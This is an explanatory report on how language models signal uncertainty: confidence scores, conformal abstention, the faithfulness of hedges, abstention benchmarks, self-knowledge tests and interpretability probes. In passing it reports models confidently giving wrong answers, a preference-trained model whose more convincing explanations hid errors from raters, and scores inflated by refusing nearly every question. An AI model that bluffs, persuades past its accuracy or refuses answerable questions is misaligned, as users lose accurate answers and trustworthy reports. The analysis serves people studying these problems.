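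The mathematics average overstates the gain. It rose by 0.129 from one stated confidence to the combination with two samples, but most of that comes from AIME, a set of only 60 competition problems, where the gain was 0.231. On the two larger sets, with over 1,300 problems each, the gains were 0.068 and 0.090, closer to the 0.064 in the other subjects.

Del and colleagues write that agreement does not overtake stated confidence with up to eight samples. This holds for the averages in the table but not for every subject. With eight samples, agreement led on AIME (0.900 against 0.817) and law (0.668 against 0.594), and by less than 0.01 in physics and engineering. An agent that handles contracts might therefore do better with agreement than with stated confidence, although combining the two did better than either alone on law too.

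Agreement between samples was also a weaker measure of confidence when gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly for the same total number of tokens. In a long chain of reasoning, the model can try and discard several answers before settling on one, so some of the variation that used to appear between samples may now occur within a single sample.

Del and colleagues did not test token probabilities or P(True), and they did not measure calibration. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) includes P(True) in a smaller comparison, which used gpt-4.1-mini, a non-reasoning model, on 50 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, followed by stated confidence at 0.21 and P(True) at 0.19. But stated confidence had a smaller, and so better, area under the risk–coverage curve than agreement (0.30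 compared with 0.44). With only 50 questions, all these differences could be due to chance. On AIME problems, the program could extract a stated confidence in only 3 of 50 cases.

Token probabilities work better than stated confidence when false alarms must be rare. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) used models to detect unsafe requests and hallucinations, with thresholds that allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless cases. Stated confidence caught 15.5% of the real cases when the model reasoned first and 10% when it did not. Token probabilities caught more in both conditions. A threshold this strict requires fine distinctions among the highest scores, and stated numbers tend to tie there.

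For a reasoning model that answers questions, the evidence best supports sampling two answers and having the model state its confidence in each. None of these comparisons tests every method on one leading closed model from 2026, so a firm that uses such a model should run its own test on graded answers from its work.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Whichever score an agent uses, it needs a threshold above which the agent answers. Conformal methods use graded examples to set that threshold with a guarantee. The original version, conformal prediction, returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This suits multiple-choice questions, but in free text the right answer can be worded in too many ways to list. Methods that use sampled answers as the list fail when the right answer is not among them.

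Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, apply the idea to the choice between answering and saying "I don't know". A developer collects $n$ graded questions and computes an uncertainty score for the model's answer to each, for instance from its token probabilities. The threshold $\tau$ is the score in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, counting from the smallest, where $\alpha$ is the share of questions the developer is willing to skip. The model answers a new question if its score is at most $\tau$, and then

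$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \Pr(\text{the model answers}) \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 99 graded questions and $\alpha = 0.2$, the threshold is the 80th smallest score. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It passes in 80 of them, so the probability of answering is 80%.

This guarantee concerns how often the model answers, not how often it is right, and a random number would satisfy it just as well as a good uncertainty score. Xu and colleagues derive a second bound with Bayes' rule:

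$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{the model answers}) \;\ge\; \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}} \cdot \frac{c}{n}$$

Here $c$ is the number of right answers among the graded ones, and $1-\beta$ is a lower bound on the share of right answers that pass the threshold. Suppose 60 of the 99 answers are right and 57 of those pass. Then $1-\beta$ is 57/61, or 0.93, and the bound is 0.70, compared with an accuracy of 0.61 without abstention. If the score were random, about 48 of the 60 would pass, and the bound would be 0.59. The gain therefore depends on how well the score separates right from wrong answers.

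An earlier method, by Yadkori and colleagues, limits the probability, over all questions, that the model answers and is wrong. A model can meet a 10% limit by answering only 20% of questions, even if half of those answers are wrong. A bound on the accuracy of the answers given is more useful to someone who has to act on them.

The second bound is closer to an estimate than a guarantee, because the formula treats the accuracy in the sample, $c/n$, as the true accuracy. With 99 questions, an observed 61% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 51% to 70%.

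Both results also assume exchangeability, which means that the new question could have appeared anywhere among the graded ones without changing the probabilities. A threshold set on domestic orders gives no guarantee for overseas ones, and the assumption can also fail when an agent's next question depends on its last answer. The upper limit on how often the model answers also requires that no two scores are equal, but stated confidences are very often tied. If 40 answers tie at the threshold, all 40 pass, and the agent answers more often than the developer intended.

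Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee, like calibration, holds only on average, so results can still be poor for one group of questions. In tests on six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the answers that passed Xu and colleagues' threshold were right, more than with any other score they tried. Their score used the model's internal activations as well as its token probabilities.

### What "probably" conveys

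Most users see a hedge such as "the firm probably has 14 days", never a confidence score. The hedge is useful only if the model uses it when it is unsure and readers take it as intended.

Yona and colleagues proposed a test of the model's side in 2024. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes its two ingredients. Intrinsic confidence is high if repeated samples do not contradict the claim. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim from its wording alone. For a response with $k$ claims, the score is one minus the average difference between them:

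$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} |\mathrm{dec}_i - \mathrm{conf}_i|$$

In the pallet example, six of ten samples agree on 14 days, so the model's intrinsic confidence is 0.6. If readers take "probably" to mean 0.7, the hedged sentence scores 0.9. The flat statement "the firm has 14 days" has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.6.

A model that is nearly always consistent could score well by never hedging, so Yona and colleagues average the score evenly over all levels of intrinsic confidence. On this measure, called cMFG, leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7. Always sounding certain would score 0.5, while giving every answer the same hedge, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would score 0.75. Today's hedges therefore match the models' own variability worse than a constant "maybe" would. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), training raised OLMo2 13B's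 score to 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above that of the constant "maybe".

The hedging in a model's reasoning is not a much better signal. Del and colleagues tried six ways of eliciting a confidence number, and the weakest in all three groups of subjects was having a model read each chain of reasoning and judge confidence from its hedging. A perfect cMFG would show only that the wording matches the samples. If all ten samples give the wrong answer "30 days", stating "30 days" without a hedge is still faithful to them.

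Readers also differ in how confident they think the same sentence sounds. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) collected five people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how confident each sentence in a set sounded. Some of its examples are below.

| Wording | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm positive that…" | 85 | 95 | 90 |
| A plain statement | 70 | 85 | 78 |
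| "The general consensus is that…" | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| "I would say…" | 55 | 70 | 62 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been…" | 45 | 65 | 55 |
| "I cannot confirm…" | 25 | 45 | 35 |

The plain statement sounded more confident than the one that appealed to a consensus. Five raters are too few to set a reliable value for any phrase, but a 20-point gap between two readers of the same sentence could easily change a decision.

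In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers and colleagues measured how much readers' trust in a model's answers differs from the model's own confidence. They measured the model's confidence using token probabilities for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions, and P(True) for gpt-4o-mini on trivia. The 301 participants, all in the United States, saw only the question and the model's explanation of its answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

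In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The models' own confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people's judgments did. In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that the models had written in three lengths and with three levels of expressed confidence. People trusted longer explanations more, even when they were no more accurate. Among explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, people overestimated accuracy less, and their judgments came closer to the model's confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

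The size of the overestimate may be different in everyday use. The researchers chose questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Many of the questions were also too hard for people without specialist knowledge, who had to rely mostly on the wording.

More recently, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) found less encouraging evidence about hedges. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, they measured whether an explanation helps a reader decide if an answer is right, and found that matching the wording to the model's confidence did not help. The readers in that test were three language models, which they chose as stand-ins for people after comparing them with 19 students on 40 maths problems, so Steyvers and colleagues have more direct evidence about people. But the students also gained nothing from explanations, judging 83.6% of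 the answers correctly without one and 80.9% with one.

Zhu and colleagues also followed a small model, Tulu3.1-8B, through its training. They looked at wrong maths answers that had fooled raters when shown without an explanation. When the raters saw explanations from an early version of the model, they caught 71.7% of these errors. The model's explanations became more convincing after it was trained on people's preferences, and the raters then caught only 60.2%.

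In mathematics, it did help to compare an explanation with other samples from the same model and point out where they conflicted. For the purchasing agent, this means telling Marta that six runs gave 14 days and three gave 30. This is more useful to her than "probably 14 days" because she knows which figure in the contract to check.

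## Testing whether models decline questions they cannot answer

Marta can read the contract to settle whether the firm has 14 or 30 days. The purchasing agent has no answer to some other questions and should abstain. Its next step should depend on why the answer is missing.

| Why there is no answer | Question to the purchasing agent | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The model has not learned it | "Which customs office handles Halden's exports?" | Look it up, or admit the gap |
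| Nobody knows it | "Will snow close the mountain pass next March?" | Explain this, perhaps with a probability |
| The question has a false premise | "Why did Halden cancel order 118?" (Halden shipped it) | Correct the premise |
| The question lacks a detail | "When will the order arrive?" (two orders are open) | Ask which order |

No model can know whether it will snow next March, and a question that fits two orders is ambiguous to any reader. But the training data of only some models may have covered the customs office. To decline the question about that office when it should, a model needs some information about itself, or at least about what models like it tend to know.

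### Questions that no model should answer

Yin and colleagues published an early test, SelfAware, in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). It mixes questions that are subjective, speculative or without scientific consensus with similar questions that do have answers. The researchers ran 20 models and used a program to look for expressions of uncertainty in the replies. GPT-4 did best, with an F1 score of about 75% compared with about 85% for people. (F1 is high only if a model flags most of the unanswerable questions and few of the others.)

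Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) point out in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* that no one can answer SelfAware's questions. A model could do well on them by learning what such questions look like, since people usually hedge when they write about topics like the meaning of life. That skill is useful, but it has little to do with the customs office example.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is broader and combines 20 datasets. It includes questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing context, as well as questions that are subjective, rely on information that has gone out of date, or leave the asker's intention unclear. Some of the datasets consist of ordinary maths or science problems with a necessary fact removed. An example would be working out how many pallets are left on a lorry after it delivers twelve, without being given the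 starting number.

The researchers tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at declining questions they could not answer. Training a model to reason at length made it 24% worse at this on average, and performance fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training focuses on. A carefully written system prompt helped, but the researchers did not think it gave models the ability they lacked.

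The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 24% may not describe the reasoning models of late 2026. It is still a reason not to assume that a model that solves harder problems will also recognize when a problem has no solution. The purchasing agent gets many requests with a missing detail, and a reasoning model that fills in a plausible number would cause more trouble than one that stops to ask.

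### AA-Omniscience

AbstentionBench includes many questions that any model should decline. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Every question has a short, definite answer, so a model should decline only if it has not learned that answer. The original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software. An automated program using GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models get no tools and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

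Another model grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain of the exact value" counts as not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the two main measures are

$$\text{Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

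The hallucination rate is easy to misread. It leaves out the correct answers, so a rate of 80% does not mean that 80% of a model's answers are false. It means that when the model failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 80% of the time instead of declining or being imprecise. Writing $A$ for accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) and $H$ for the hallucination rate, the index is

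$$\text{Index} = 100\,\big[A - H(1-A)\big]$$

The term $H(1-A)$ is the share of all questions answered incorrectly. A reader can calculate any of the three published figures from the other two.

The grading rules are lenient toward hedged guesses. One example given to the grading model is a question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. In the sample reply, the model doesn't claim to know the answer but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply is graded as not attempted. It would have received the same grade if both names were wrong, so a model can avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by putting "I don't know" before its guess.

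At launch in November 2025, the highest index among 36 models was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three models scored above zero. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly, compared with 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so its index was about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but had a higher index than GPT-5 because its hallucination rate was 26%.

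Scores rose quickly after that. In a copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard from 16 September 2026, still on the original version, GPT-6 Astra led with 44. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 with an accuracy of 67%, so it answered about 24% of the questions wrong, compared with 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Yet its hallucination rate was about 73%, compared with 49% for the older model. Fable 5.1 answered far more questions correctly, but it guessed more often on the rest. The two hallucination rates cover different sets of questions, and Fable 5.1's set may be harder.

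Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark in October 2026 with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, corrected others and added new ones. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. On 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The index is now called the Net Score, but the formula is the same. OpenAI and Google have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, so the order may have changed.

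### Knowing more or guessing less

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1, at 68%, but Carbon's index was higher. The table shows how each model's answers divide per 100 questions. Several entries were calculated from rounded figures using the formula above, so they may be off by a point or more.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Index |
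|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

Leaving aside partly right answers, about 76% of Fable 5.1's answers were right, compared with about 93% of Carbon's. Someone who can check every answer would do better with Fable 5.1, because it gives more right answers in total. Carbon looks safer for the purchasing agent, which often acts without anyone checking.

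How much safer Carbon is than Fable 5.1 depends on how bad a wrong answer is. The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which matches a threshold of $t = 0.5$ in the Behavioral Alignment Score. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. Fable 5.1 would then score 57 and Carbon about 56, nearly a tie. If a wrong answer subtracted three times what a right one adds, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Carbon about 44. The ranking therefore depends as much on the chosen penalty as on the models.

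Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its index score was not among the three highest. An index of 46 or less at that rate means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It may know less than Carbon, or it may decline questions that it could have answered. Models never have to answer a question they have declined, so the scores can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

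Comparing two versions of one model comes closer to testing whether models decline the questions they cannot answer. In an earlier copy of the original leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview an index of 16 with 56% accuracy. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had an index of 33 with 55% accuracy. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points. Wrong answers fell from about 40% of all questions to 22%, while right answers hardly changed. If the newer model had only become more reluctant to answer, declining the same number of extra questions at random, its accuracy would have fallen to about 45%.

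So the extra refusals fell mostly on questions that the older model got wrong. This is decent but inconclusive evidence that the newer model can tell which of its answers to withhold. The newer model may also have learned more and declined some questions it knew the answers to, with the two changes cancelling out.

### Refusing nearly everything

A model can reach a low hallucination rate without being able to tell which questions it can answer. Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 30 right and 70 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 70/70, or 100%, and its index is −40. A developer then adds a program that replaces 90 of the answers, chosen at random, with "I don't know". About 3 right and 7 wrong answers remain, so the hallucination rate drops to 7/97, or about 7%, and the index rises to about −4. Of the answers the model still gives, about 30% are right, as before.

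Something similar happens with very small models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) gives MiniCPM5-1B, which has one billion parameters, an index of −1 on the original benchmark. Other models of about that size scored between −70 and −89. MiniCPM5-1B declined the vast majority of the questions, and in September 2026 it had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, 1%. Together, an index of −1 and a hallucination rate of 1% imply that the model answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly.

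Its larger relative MiniCPM5-2B attempted 29% of the questions and answered 8% of all questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Its hallucination rate was 22%, but it answered about 20% of all questions incorrectly, which is about 70% of those it attempted. Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 69% on the newer version, but only about a quarter of its answers were wrong. The small model's answers were therefore far less trustworthy, although a buyer who compared only the hallucination rates would conclude the opposite.

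Artificial Analysis says declining is more honest for a model that knows so little, and it probably is. But a program that always printed "I don't know" would have a hallucination rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that it would also have an index of zero, which would have put it fourth out of 36 at launch. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the company's overall Intelligence Index, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for one minus the hallucination rate, so the program would get all 5 of the latter. A hallucination rate should therefore appear alongside an accuracy figure, and preferably also the share of given answers that were right.

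The preprint by Şenol, Bernard and Liu has this problem in a stronger form. They tested 14 models in August 2026 on 3,000 questions of four kinds: invented people, places and things; events after the model's training data ended; obscure facts; and documents with the requested value blacked out. Their "epistemic honesty" score weights three quantities:

$$0.30\,(\text{share declined or hedged}) + 0.45\,(1 - \text{share flatly wrong}) + 0.25\,(1 - \text{ECE})$$

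The calibration error in the last term covers only unhedged answers. Scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. A model that declined nearly every question would get almost full marks on the first two terms. It would therefore score about 0.75 or more regardless of its calibration, which is higher than ten of the 14 models. The score hardly penalises unnecessary refusals because most of the questions are meant to be ones the model cannot answer.

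The labels are also rough. A program sorted the replies by fixed rules, and when two people labelled 560 of them, the program's labels matched theirs only moderately well (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The program undercounted restraint by about 14 percentage points on average, but by less for the Claude models, which took the top four places. Those four stayed on top when the researchers used the human labels. The study also excluded replies that used reasoning, so it provides little evidence of how leading models behave in normal use. Şenol and colleagues make no claim about self-knowledge inside the models.

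Two of its findings are still useful. Models that scored well on invented entities also tended to score well on later events and obscure facts, but scores on blacked-out documents showed no clear relation to the other three. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented entities and first on blacked-out documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first on invented entities and eleventh on blacked-out documents. With only 14 models, the correlation between scores on those two tests could be anything from clearly negative to moderately positive. Even so, a firm whose agent mainly reads contracts should test it on contracts with missing clauses rather than on made-up names.

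The other finding comes from a control that most tests of abstention lack. The researchers restored the blacked-out values and asked the same questions again. Models declined to answer on 96.6% of the documents with a missing value and answered correctly on 99.2% of the restored ones. They did both in 95.8% of the pairs, while a model that refused every question would have failed every pair. No such pairs exist for the other three kinds of question, where the rate of declining varied most.

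### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

Suppose the purchasing agent declines the question about the customs office but answers one about the capital of France. It may have some access to what it has learned, or it may only know that small customs offices are more obscure than capitals. Models that learned from similar text tend to miss the same questions, so a model with no information about itself can still decline the right ones by judging how difficult questions are in general.

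Question difficulty alone can predict fairly well which questions a model answers correctly. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 50 and both are wrong on 30. Only A is right on 10, and only B is right on the other 10. Predicting that A is right exactly where B is right requires no information about A, yet the prediction is correct for 80 of the 100 questions and has an AUROC of 0.79. Many published methods for measuring a model's confidence do no better. Only the 20 questions on which the models differ can show whether A's confidence reflects something specific to A rather than how hard the questions are.

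Researchers therefore test for *privileged access*, meaning information about a model that the model itself can use and an outside observer cannot. Let $s_{A \to A}$ be A's forecast of its own correctness and $s_{B \to A}$ be B's forecast of A's correctness. Privileged access predicts that

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(s_{A \to A}) > \mathrm{AUROC}(s_{B \to A})$$

For a fair comparison, B needs the same evidence as A, including as many of A's past results, and the two should be about equally capable. If B is much stronger, it may spot A's mistakes just by knowing the right answers, so B doing better would not show that A lacks access to itself. If B is much weaker, A may do better just because it is more capable. Kadavath and colleagues' earlier finding that models judged smaller models' answers better than their own does not settle whether models have access to themselves, because it changed whose answers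 were judged and not who judged them.

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models to predict features of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as the second character of their reply to a prompt. They then trained a different model on records of the first model's behaviour and asked it to make the same predictions. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was generally the more capable model, so its lower score is hard to attribute to weaker ability. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself moved toward the new behaviour.

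The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks. A more serious limit here is that the study tested whether models could predict their own behaviour, not whether their answers were correct. A model could predict the second character of its reply by working out the reply internally and reading off the character, which is roughly the mechanism that Binder and colleagues suggest. In the same way, the purchasing agent could predict that it would answer "30 days" about the pallets without knowing that the contract allows 14.

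In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked 21 open models about grammar and about which words were likely to come next, then compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the text. If a model had privileged access, its replies should have matched its own probabilities better than a very similar model's probabilities, but they did not. This comparison is demanding because nearly identical models differ so little that self-knowledge could give only a small advantage, but it is also the comparison least open to the objection that the models differ in ability.

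*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tests correctness directly and also reports a negative result. A model predicting whether its own answers were right generally did no better than an unrelated model predicting the same thing. Evidence that an outsider can see, such as past results, helped more. Predictors trained on graded answers from many models learned patterns that carried over to other models and datasets, and the wording of an answer was a strong clue to whether it was right.

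On this evidence, models can have some privileged access to what they are about to do, but nobody has shown convincingly that they use it to judge whether their answers are right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's well-chosen refusals could be explained with or without such access, and so could the success of Kadavath and colleagues in training models to predict in advance whether they would answer correctly. The studies are from 2022 to 2025, and stronger models may do better, so the question is open for the leading models of late 2026.

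A general sense of which questions are difficult is often good enough for the purchasing agent. If the agent predicts its own errors accurately, Marta has no reason to care how it does so, and the firm could instead have a second model make the predictions from a record of the agent's past answers. A general sense of difficulty is less reliable when the agent's knowledge is unusual. An agent trained on the firm's own files, for example, may have learned Halden's delivery terms but have an outdated version of a famous trade rule. If it relied on general difficulty, it would decline questions about the delivery terms that it could answer correctly, and it would answer questions about the trade rule incorrectly.

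All of these tests rely on a model's written responses. The model's activations may contain a better signal of what it has learned, even where its written forecasts show no sign of that knowledge.

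## Signals of knowledge and ignorance inside the model

Before a language model outputs a token, it computes activations for every token in its context, layer by layer. Anyone running an open-weight model can save these activations and check whether they differ between right and wrong answers. If they do, a program monitoring the purchasing agent's activations could warn Marta about a wrong answer even when the agent states it confidently.

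### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. The researcher collects statements labelled true or false, runs the model on each and saves the activations $h$ at one layer and one token, often the last. The simplest kind of probe gives each number in $h$ a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

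$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and constant $b$ until $p$ is high for true statements and low for false ones. The language model itself stays the same. The researcher then tests the probe on new statements.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell published an early truth probe, a small neural network that classified statements about cities, animals, chemical elements and other topics as true or false. They made most of the false statements by substituting a random value, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". To stop the probe from merely learning one topic, they tested it on a topic left out of its training. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, an average accuracy of 83% at the best layer of Llama 2 7B. Showing a model a few labelled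 examples and asking it to label the next statement gave only about 54%.

A probe's success shows that the activations contain information related to truth, but the model may not use it. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that a linear probe could detect whether a passage contained the answer to a question, even when the model answered a question it should have declined. Each probe needed only 800 training examples, and a probe trained on one set of questions also worked on others.

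To find out whether a model uses such information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Slobodkin and colleagues describe one method, erasure, which changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from recovering whether the question is answerable. If the model then abstains less often, it was using the information that erasure removed.

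### Where truth probes fail

A probe can also pick up something that only tends to accompany truth. One false statement in Azaria and Mitchell's data was "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which is so unlike ordinary text that a probe might detect the oddity rather than the falsehood. Servedio and colleagues therefore built a harder set, with false statements to which the language model assigned about the same probability as the true ones. Oddity explains only part of the probe's success, because Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe still reached 74% on this set with Llama 2 7B, or 77% when trained on the harder statements.

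The probe did much worse on answers that the models had written themselves. Servedio and colleagues had Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B answer each trivia question ten times, and kept the questions with about half of the answers right. Even after training on such answers, the probes averaged only about 56% to 59% accuracy, depending on the model and layer, compared with about 50% for guessing.

This test is unusually hard because every question selected has about as many right answers as wrong ones, so detecting that a question is difficult doesn't help a probe. In other tests, difficulty alone can predict many errors, as it can for an outside observer. The low accuracy here suggests that truth probes succeed in easier tests partly by detecting difficulty, though Llama 2 and OPT are old models and a newer one might do better.

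### Answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid the problem of difficulty in another way, by comparing different answers to the same question. For a question $q$ with right answers $A$ and plausible wrong answers $W$, they measure knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\big]$$

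The score $S$ can come from the model's outputs, as token probabilities and P(True) do, or from a probe that reads the model's activations for the question and a candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher average $K_q$ than every output-based score.

One of the questions for Gemma 2 9B was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives three of the scores for each candidate.

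| Candidate | Right? | Token probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Token probability scores the right answer higher in three pairs, P(True) in five and the probe in all eight. The model never gave "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 sampled answers.

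The study tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions covering spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the best outside score, but the gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

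The probe's training data excluded facts from the test, so the probe itself could not have memorised who makes the B58. It could still have learned shortcuts, such as favouring a manufacturer whose name appears in the question. But such shortcuts would help much less with questions about authors, and the probe beat every outside score on all four kinds of question in all three models. Shortcuts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

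Hidden knowledge in this sense is of limited use as a warning. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, so a program that accepted answers above 0.5 would have rejected every candidate, including the right ones. Ranking also helps only if the right answer is among the candidates. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the right answer to any list that lacked it, but this requires already knowing the answer.

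### Familiar names

A model may also carry a more general signal of whether it recognises what a question is about. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Most of the $a_j$ are zero for any one token, and many of the directions $d_j$ correspond to something recognisable. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four types, some directions were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, one was active for the film *12 Angry Men* and another for the invented "20 Angry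 Men".

These directions also influence what the model writes, which a probe alone cannot show. Adding a multiple of the "unknown" direction to the activations made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question in a test on unknown entities. When the researchers changed the model's weights so that no layer could write to that direction, it declined far fewer. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it could make the model invent facts. Asked when the made-up player Wilson Brown was born, the model normally said it had no access to such information. With the "known" direction strengthened, it called him a baseball player and gave his date of birth as 1 August 1994.

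These changes were large, with an added vector about twice as long as the activation itself, and their effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. But researchers who traced activations in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 found a similar mechanism. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, which are directions much like Ferrando and colleagues', so the model declines by default. A familiar name activates other features that suppress the "can't answer" ones. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about the unknown Michael Batkin, it replies with an apology that it can find no record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

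The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. His name had activated some of the "known answer" features, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model declined without any intervention when asked about a less familiar researcher.

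This account of Claude 3.5 Haiku is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features alone did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, so other parts of the model must also affect the decision. Still, the Karpathy example shows why recognising a name is a poor substitute for knowing a fact. An agent may know a lot about a large shipping company but not its current surcharge.

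### Errors that look like knowledge

Familiarity may also help a model retrieve a wrong answer. In Gemma 2, certain attention heads carry facts from the name to the place where the answer begins, and strengthening the "unknown" direction reduces their attention to the name. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) block this kind of attention to separate two kinds of error.

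They give a model an unfinished sentence, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and record its probabilities for the next token. Then they run it again while preventing attention from reaching the subject, "Barack Obama". If the model relied on what it had learned about Obama, the probabilities should change a great deal. They measure the change between the original probabilities $P$ and the new ones $Q$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

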